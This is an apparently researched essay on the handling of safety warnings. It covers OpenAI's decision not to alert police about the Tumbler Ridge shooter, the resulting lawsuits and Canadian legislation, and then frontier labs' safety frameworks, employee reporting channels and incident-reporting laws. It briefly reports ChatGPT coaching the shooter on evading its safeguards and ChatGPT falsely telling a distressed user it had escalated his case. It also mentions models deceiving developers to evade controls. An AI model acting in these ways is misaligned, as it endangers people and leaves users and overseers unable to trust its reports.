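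The plaintiffs' accounts of who overruled the team have changed. British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders did, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). People who were at the school during the attack blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. One of them, a teacher, alleges that Lehane or a subordinate made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The teacher alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without first-hand knowledge.

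Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT might settle how alarming they were, but only some of them are public. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist revealed extracts in September 2026 and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

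### Did a dozen employees leave it to each other?

About a dozen people at OpenAI knew about the account, and none of them called the police. Diffusion of responsibility is a poor explanation for this, because several employees took the case to managers with the authority to make a referral, and the managers decided against it. The outcome resembles that of Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, but the students who failed to help in that experiment told nobody.

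Diffusion of responsibility may have played a small part after managers decided not to alert the police. Any employee who disagreed could have called the RCMP, and each might have hoped a colleague would. But they had stronger reasons not to, since calling would have meant defying their managers and disclosing a user's private conversations. Employees who think an AI model itself is dangerous can face a similar choice when managers reject their warnings.

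### A threshold of "credible and imminent" risk

A deliberate decision fits the evidence better. OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that the company considered a referral and decided against it, but they disagree about why.

OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for police referral. The plaintiffs allege that the company wanted to avoid having to contact the police every time its safety team found such a user (complaints quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). They also allege that it feared legal liability before a planned IPO and was protecting its reputation. These explanations are compatible, because a company worried about liability or workload could set a high threshold and then apply it honestly.

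An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat can be credible without being imminent. The plaintiffs say the safety team found a credible threat, and the attack came about eight months after the flag. The team and its managers could therefore have agreed that the user was dangerous and disagreed only about whether the rule covered her. But in February, OpenAI told CBS News it had concluded that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm.

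Imminence is a less suitable test for a chatbot company than for a police officer deciding whether to break down a door. The company sees only what the user types, and a person planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot the date. Once the company closes the account, it can also no longer see whether an attack is getting closer.

OpenAI did not commit to calling the police even when a case was above the threshold. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, it said only that it "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers decided that someone else was in immediate physical danger.

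### Too few people to read the chats

In the same post, OpenAI described its reviewers as a small team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must search millions of messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who did this work, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

A shortage of reviewers can't explain the decision of June 2025, because about a dozen people spent time on the alert, which is probably far more attention than most flagged accounts receive. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing the families, the shooter later continued the same conversations from the second account. If that is right, either the software failed to flag them or nobody read the flags in time, which a shortage of reviewers could explain.

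The number of reviewers may also affect the threshold. A team that is behind has a reason to set aside cases that aren't urgent, and requiring a threat to be "imminent" is a convenient way to do that.

Legal requirements partly determine what OpenAI's investigators look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, describes a period when they were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because of their legal obligations, child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

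### The second account

OpenAI calls the closure of the first account a ban. O'Leary admitted that the company's system for recognising people who return after a ban had missed Van Rootselaar. OpenAI shared the second account with the police when it discovered that account after the attack.

The families dispute that the shooter evaded anything. Their complaints quote a customer-service message, which Dupré describes in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*. In it, OpenAI told users who had lost an account that they could return with the same e-mail address after 30 days, or immediately with a different one, and explained how to create an alias that its system would treat as a new address. The message refers to the "deletion" of an account, so OpenAI may have written it for people who had closed their own, but the families say that it also went to banned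 users.

The second account was apparently in the shooter's real name, since OpenAI found it after the name became public. Checking the names on new accounts against those of people banned for violence might have caught it, but would also have flagged innocent people with the same names.

Banning the account was the action OpenAI's reviewers had clear authority to take, and it dealt with the breach of the company's rules. It did little about the danger to other people, because it left Van Rootselaar with whatever plans and weapons she already had and alerted nobody outside the company.

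### What a call to the police might have changed

British Columbia claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The police already knew of the shooter from earlier dealings with her (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*, 2026).

The police's earlier dealings with the shooter make the province's claim more plausible in one respect. Officers who recognised her name could have combined the chats with what was in their own files, whereas they might have given low priority to a warning about a stranger. But those earlier dealings had not prevented the attack. Officers might also have visited her in June, found no grounds to detain her, and taken no further action in the eight months before the attack.

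The gaming platform Roblox also had relevant information. Van Rootselaar had allegedly used it to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. As with the reports about the MD-11's bearings, each organisation had information that would have looked more serious alongside what the others had.

### How OpenAI refers users to the police now

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria several months earlier with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

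That judgement was easy to make because the company already knew about the attack. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 2026, it could have used the new criteria to review accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software first scans conversations and behaviour. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which can consider longer passages. Trained staff then review each flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case.

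OpenAI investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, and staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. It has promised to set up direct contacts with the police in Canada so that warnings arrive quickly.

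| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Response | "May refer" to police | "We notify" police |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | User need not state them |

OpenAI kept the word "imminent" but gave its staff more freedom to infer imminence. Changing "may refer" to "we notify" made the policy sound mandatory, but OpenAI set this rule for itself and can withdraw it. The April post sets no deadline for any step. It also describes no follow-up after the police receive the warning, such as checking that an officer has read it or sending further messages from the same user. The process is weaker on follow-up than Kaiser Permanente's, in which a remote nurse checks that the patient was evaluated.

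Users who try to report a conversation themselves may not reach anybody. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent weeks in a delusional exchange in which ChatGPT encouraged him to think that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that these claims were false and that ChatGPT had sent no alert.

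### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many users or conversations they came from, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

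The total therefore can't show whether OpenAI has become better at spotting danger or only more willing to make referrals. It leaves out the cases most relevant to a comparison with Tumbler Ridge, in which reviewers considered a referral and decided against it. It also doesn't show how long OpenAI took over each case or how many of the users turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than it refers violent users. It sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The gap fits the pattern in which a company does more of what the law requires, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI refers too few violent users. Companies can detect known abuse images by matching files, while a violent message may be fiction, anger or a joke.

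One of the two cases OpenAI cited as evidence involved a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. He is accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and Brazilian police arrested him. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and court proceedings are still to come.

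Two months is a long time for such conversations to continue. OpenAI may have noticed them late or waited until they met its threshold, or the warning may have spent weeks passing between agencies. At each handoff, the next recipient could set the case aside. The direct contacts promised to Canada would remove at least one of these handoffs.

The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested in about the third week of June, so his referral cannot have been one of the 200 or more that OpenAI made from July. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked information that might have shown whether he was making plans or responding to suggestions.

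The other case involved cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida, where police would have had a victim to protect as well as a suspect to find.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering the second half of 2026. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

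The police are not always the best people to alert. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring users at risk of self-harm to law enforcement, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. It has since set up a different escalation process for some of these users.

Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's, but they cannot read the teenager's conversations. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by e-mail, text message or phone notification, sharing only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar notifications.

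A parent has a stronger reason to respond than most recipients of an alert, and can act at once by going to the child's room. But the parent must have already linked the accounts, and OpenAI says only that it "may" send an alert, so its reviewers again decide whether to send one. An adult who wants to keep a crisis secret can choose not to name a contact.

The alerts have also failed in practice, as *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October 2026. The same week, the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media found that safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026). A parent who relies on these alerts may take silence to mean that all is well and watch less closely than a parent without them.

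OpenAI introduced parental alerts months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, too late for them to have flagged it. The alerts are also meant for signs of distress, so a teenager who calmly describes an attack on other people might not trigger one.

### The families' and British Columbia's lawsuits

In late April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Six had lost a relative at the school. The seventh, which had first sued in Canada, is the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe brain injuries. The families accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police, designing a dangerous product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. Altman had apologised to the town for not alerting the police a few days before the families sued.

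On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said these suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued in the same court on 21 September. It is seeking money for the costs of the attack, including mental health care and a replacement school, and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

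Such an order could create, at least for OpenAI, the duty to warn that it did not have in June 2025. Damages would work less directly, by making a failure to warn expensive. The plaintiffs first have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed something to people who were not its customers, and that a warning would probably have changed what happened. The second may be harder to prove, because so much time passed and little is public about what the RCMP would have done.

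Florida sued OpenAI in June over a different kind of warning, accusing the company of failing to tell users that ChatGPT could be dangerous.

OpenAI has backed a bill in Illinois that would protect it from liability when AI plays a part in killing or injuring 100 or more people, Wired reported. The Tumbler Ridge attack, with about 35 dead and wounded, falls well below that number.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 requires

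The Canadian government introduced an online safety bill on 10 June 2026, four months after the attack. As introduced, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) requires a chatbot company to disclose how it decides whether to tell the police about a dangerous user, but does not require it to tell them.

Under section 58, the company must give a new Digital Safety Commission a plan that includes "the criteria and processes, if any" it uses to decide whether to notify the police. The section covers content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Because of the words "if any", a company can comply by stating that it has no criteria, and any criteria it does have can be as strict as it likes.

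The plan must also state how many times the company notified the police, which agencies it told, and in what circumstances. The company must publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. That would give the public much of what OpenAI left out in October, but not the number of cases that a company considered and rejected.

Section 51 does create a duty to act when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. This may help someone who is in despair or undecided, but a user determined to attack a school can close the window without anyone else learning of their intention.

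The government could go further without a new law. Section 52 requires companies to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express such intentions. The wording looks broad enough to include calling the police, though it is unclear whether a government would use it that way.

Section 56 of the bill also requires companies to let users flag a failure to deal with someone who has expressed violent or suicidal intentions, and to confirm receipt of the flag. It does not require the company to act on the flag, though the plan must describe how the company assessed such flags and what it did.

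Canadian law already requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material, and the bill leaves that requirement in place. The government therefore had a model for compulsory reporting but chose not to extend it to threats of violence.

### Therapists' duty to protect

Supporters of compulsory reporting can point to a rule for therapists that also came from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they found him rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

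In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

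The therapist's case most resembles OpenAI's at the point where a professional raised the alarm and a superior stopped the response. If the plaintiffs are right about the safety team's recommendation, OpenAI cannot argue that nobody had recognised the danger. OpenAI also had a written record of what the user had said, whereas a therapist relies on memory and notes.

The comparison has limits, because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess them and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI's reviewers read messages from strangers who may be writing fiction. The reviewers are also responsible for hundreds of millions of users. The narrower California rule might not have covered Tumbler Ridge unless the shooter had made it clear whom she meant to attack.

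### Privacy and compulsory reporting

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the non-profit Maiden Labs, argues that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He told NPR that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except those "who make money from it". A legal duty would take at least part of the decision away from managers who have an interest in avoiding bad publicity.

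The main objection is privacy. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and a company that could face penalties for missing a threat would have a reason to read more of their conversations. When OpenAI revealed in August 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police, some users were furious. One complained, in a comment collected by Futurism, that the response to a harmful product was to "call the police" instead of improving it. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech group, replied in effect that people who had demanded guardrails were now getting them.

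Surveillance could also make the public less safe. A person who expects a visit from the police may stop talking about their violent thoughts, or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. A dissenting judge made much the same argument in the Tarasoff case, warning that patients who could not count on confidentiality would avoid treatment. Unlike a therapist, OpenAI offers no treatment, but it tries to steer users towards people who do.

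A broad duty would also produce many mistaken reports, because very few people who write about violence go on to attack anyone. Mistaken reports would take up police time, as many CyberTipline reports already do, and a visit from armed officers can frighten and endanger someone who was writing fiction.

Lawmakers could require a company to call the police when its own trained reviewers conclude that a threat is credible, whether or not it is imminent, and to record the name and reasons of anyone who overrules them. This would limit the company's discretion without making it report every alarming conversation. A regulator could inspect the record. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it would have shown within days whether Altman, Lehane, Kwon or somebody else had made the decision.

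## Safety warnings inside AI companies and to their regulators

The flag on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account was a warning about a user. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, also receive warnings that a model itself may be dangerous. Many come from the companies' own tests, and others come from employees who think the tests or safeguards are inadequate. The people with the authority to delay a model are usually executives, whose company may lose money if they do.

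OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm such as a biological attack. The frameworks commit the companies to assess such a model, but let each company's executives or other insiders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California and the European Union require companies to report some serious incidents to officials, most of whom have no duty to intervene.

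### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It sets two capability thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and Critical for models that create a meaningful risk of a new kind.

Before releasing a model, staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels chosen in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that more evidence is needed. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The SAG then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

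At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group cannot "filibuster" a release. Leaders appoint the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so members who often recommend delay need those same leaders to reappoint them. A committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but neither has to review every decision.

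The framework does require a response. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with Critical capability must also have them during development. But the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI faced its first Critical warning in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra, and was pausing some work and slowing the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, and has since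 released Astra models to the public.

OpenAI slowed down before it was certain, so leaders with discretion do sometimes act on a warning. It is harder to judge whether they followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, but in its framework OpenAI promises the public only its own reasoning for releasing a model.

OpenAI was also still working out its rules. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way and that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face,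 a company that hosts AI models, as signs of growing risk.

The Financial Times and OpenAI also gave different accounts of who would assess the next warning. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given its work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. If so, one person still has an overview of all three areas.

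### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Because a model can improve between full assessments, the company also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google says it will assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may be to change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert came too early, and it could prevent alert fatigue, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by making further warnings less likely.

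Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical level can go to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not name this body or say who sits on it. Its one-paragraph governance section states that responsibilities are clearly defined across the organisation. That may be true internally, but a reader cannot tell who would be responsible for handling a warning. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin".

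The duty to add safeguards also depends on how Google uses the model. If outsiders could misuse it for a cyberattack, for example, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, not for internal use or further development. For models that could automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter because it applies during development, whichever danger the model poses.

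Google says it "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It does not say which authorities it would tell or how soon.

### What changed when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic used to have the clearest duty to act. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had reached a threshold,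 and no outside authority enforced the pledge, but an employee could point to a rule requiring the company to stop.

Anthropic replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

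Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than those already covered. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

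The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. This is a useful check, because any company in a race can make that argument. It is also the only point in the three frameworks where executives explicitly need someone else's consent to accept a risk.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two narrow situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their protection. Neither duty applies if even one serious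 competitor is careless.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and in April it added a sentence saying so after readers found the February version unclear (Anthropic, 2026). The option to pause does not replace the duty it gave up.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and reviewers | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
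| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| What must follow | Safeguards before release, and during development if Critical | A published risk analysis; delay only in narrow situations | An assessment and a response plan |
| Who else is involved | Board may review and reverse | Board and trust are informed, and must approve some reports | Not specified |

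### The companies' reasons for keeping discretion

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that one company cannot control the overall risk. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast".

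A company that pauses alone takes a loss, but the danger remains if its rivals carry on, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where one person's action helps everyone. Google makes a similar point about safeguards that work only if the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

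The argument is strongest when equally capable rivals are close behind, and weaker when a model creates a danger that no other model yet poses, because a pause would then delay that danger. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge before a warning had forced it to choose between stopping and falling behind.

The companies' other reason is that tests are imprecise. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and treats any single test result as a lower bound on what users might get a model to do. A rule that stopped development whenever a score passed a fixed number would halt some harmless models and miss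 some dangerous ones.

That is a good reason for somebody to use judgement, but not for giving the final decision to a chief executive, who also answers for revenue and release dates. A company could let an advisory group delay a release until the board had reviewed it. Mistaken delays would cost the company money, and a cautious group could hold back a useful model, but the people who assess the danger would no longer have to persuade the person under the most pressure to go ahead.

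### When an employee raises a concern

Employees may see problems that never reach the SAG or Risk Report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out two reporting procedures, and the one for misconduct is much more specific than the one for AI safety.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days. It then assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews those involved and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy. Except in unusual circumstances, the employee gets an update within 30 days. For some types of complaint, the company may check for retaliation against the employee about a month after closing the case.

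An OpenAI employee worried about a dangerous model should usually start with normal discussions at work. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team, anonymously if they wish. The team consults experts and may escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It sets no deadline, though the team will tell the employee when its review is over.

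The stated goal is to find out whether the right decision-makers have enough information. A review can therefore end properly even if the employee still thinks the decision was dangerous. OpenAI has a fair reason to treat safety concerns differently, since experts can disagree in good faith about a model and a compliance officer cannot settle the disagreement by interviewing them. But that does not explain the lack of a deadline, because the company could promise to reply within 30 days without promising to agree.

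It can also be unclear to an employee which of the two procedures applies. Intentionally breaking a safety policy counts as misconduct, while the examples of safety concerns include "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework". An employee who reports that colleagues skipped a test may not know whether they did it intentionally.

California has set a minimum standard for internal reporting channels. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, added Section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. That section requires large frontier developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

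| | OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Anthropic, breaches of its policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | All personnel, including contractors | Anthropic staff | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks |
| What they can report | Any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Possible noncompliance with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
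| Updates to the employee | When the review ends | None specified | Monthly |
| Reports to directors | If Compliance escalates | Quarterly, and promptly if a serious breach is confirmed | At least quarterly |

OpenAI's channel is open to more people and covers more subjects than the one SB 53 requires, but SB 53 has stricter rules for following up on a report. The main text of OpenAI's policy includes neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports to directors that the law requires, though OpenAI may still comply through a separate procedure. The monthly update is a modest form of closed-loop follow-up, because a company that has done nothing must tell the employee that every month.

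Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, offers staff more than one recipient, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. But the reporting channel is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which now leaves most decisions to executives. An employee who thinks those executives followed the policy and still made a dangerous choice may have no breach to report.

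Staff who get no satisfactory answer can report their concerns outside the company. OpenAI says its staff may report to an authority without telling the company first, and mentions the California attorney general's hotline. SB 53 protects the employees it covers from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger.

Others resign. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). In the same article, OpenAI says that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. A resignation can draw public attention to a problem, but the company also loses someone who was in a position to notice later problems.

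### Reports to government

A company has to classify an incident before it reports it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of warnings. Staff decide whether a warning is a safety incident, rate its severity and notify internal teams. Response teams look for the cause and try to contain the harm. OpenAI then analyses whether the law requires a report. One subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU code, but the framework does not name the person who must decide whether to report.

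Four sets of rules cover what happens after a safety warning. SB 53 already applies in California. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act.

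| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Must or can the recipient intervene? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases | Office must review the report, but the act gives it no power to stop a model | Since 1 January 2026 |
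| RAISE Act | A serious safety incident | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No duty to stop a model | From 1 January 2027 |
| Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | Must take appropriate measures within seven days | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
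| EU code | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Commission can seek restrictions or a recall under the AI Act, but need not | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

Article 73 is the only one of the four that obliges the recipient to do more than receive or review a report, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those the EU has postponed. The code, which covers frontier models directly, leaves the Commission free to decide how to respond. It does require the company to report again at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which makes the case harder to ignore after the first report.

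Most of the triggers also come late. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally means that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A test result like Astra's, showing that a model could do great damage, is not by itself an incident.

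SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office may learn about a dangerous model before anything goes wrong, but it still cannot order the company to stop using it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report, but a company that reports on time and carries on as before has met its reporting duty.

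An advantage of the narrow definitions is that a state office that receives a few reports of serious incidents a year can read each one carefully, which police cannot do with CyberTipline reports.

### What publication adds

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A public disclosure reaches people who would not see a report to California, because the state exempts companies' incident reports from its public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

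When a company discloses an incident, researchers can look for the same behaviour in other models, customers can reconsider how they use the product, and legislators can ask why it happened. Competitors can check their own systems. Similar disclosures would have helped the airlines flying the MD-11, each of which knew about only a few of the broken bearings. But none of these readers has to act, and a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out its most embarrassing cases. OpenAI's six incidents could mean that its models rarely misbehave or that the company seldom notices when they do.

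### Proposals to let a regulator block a model

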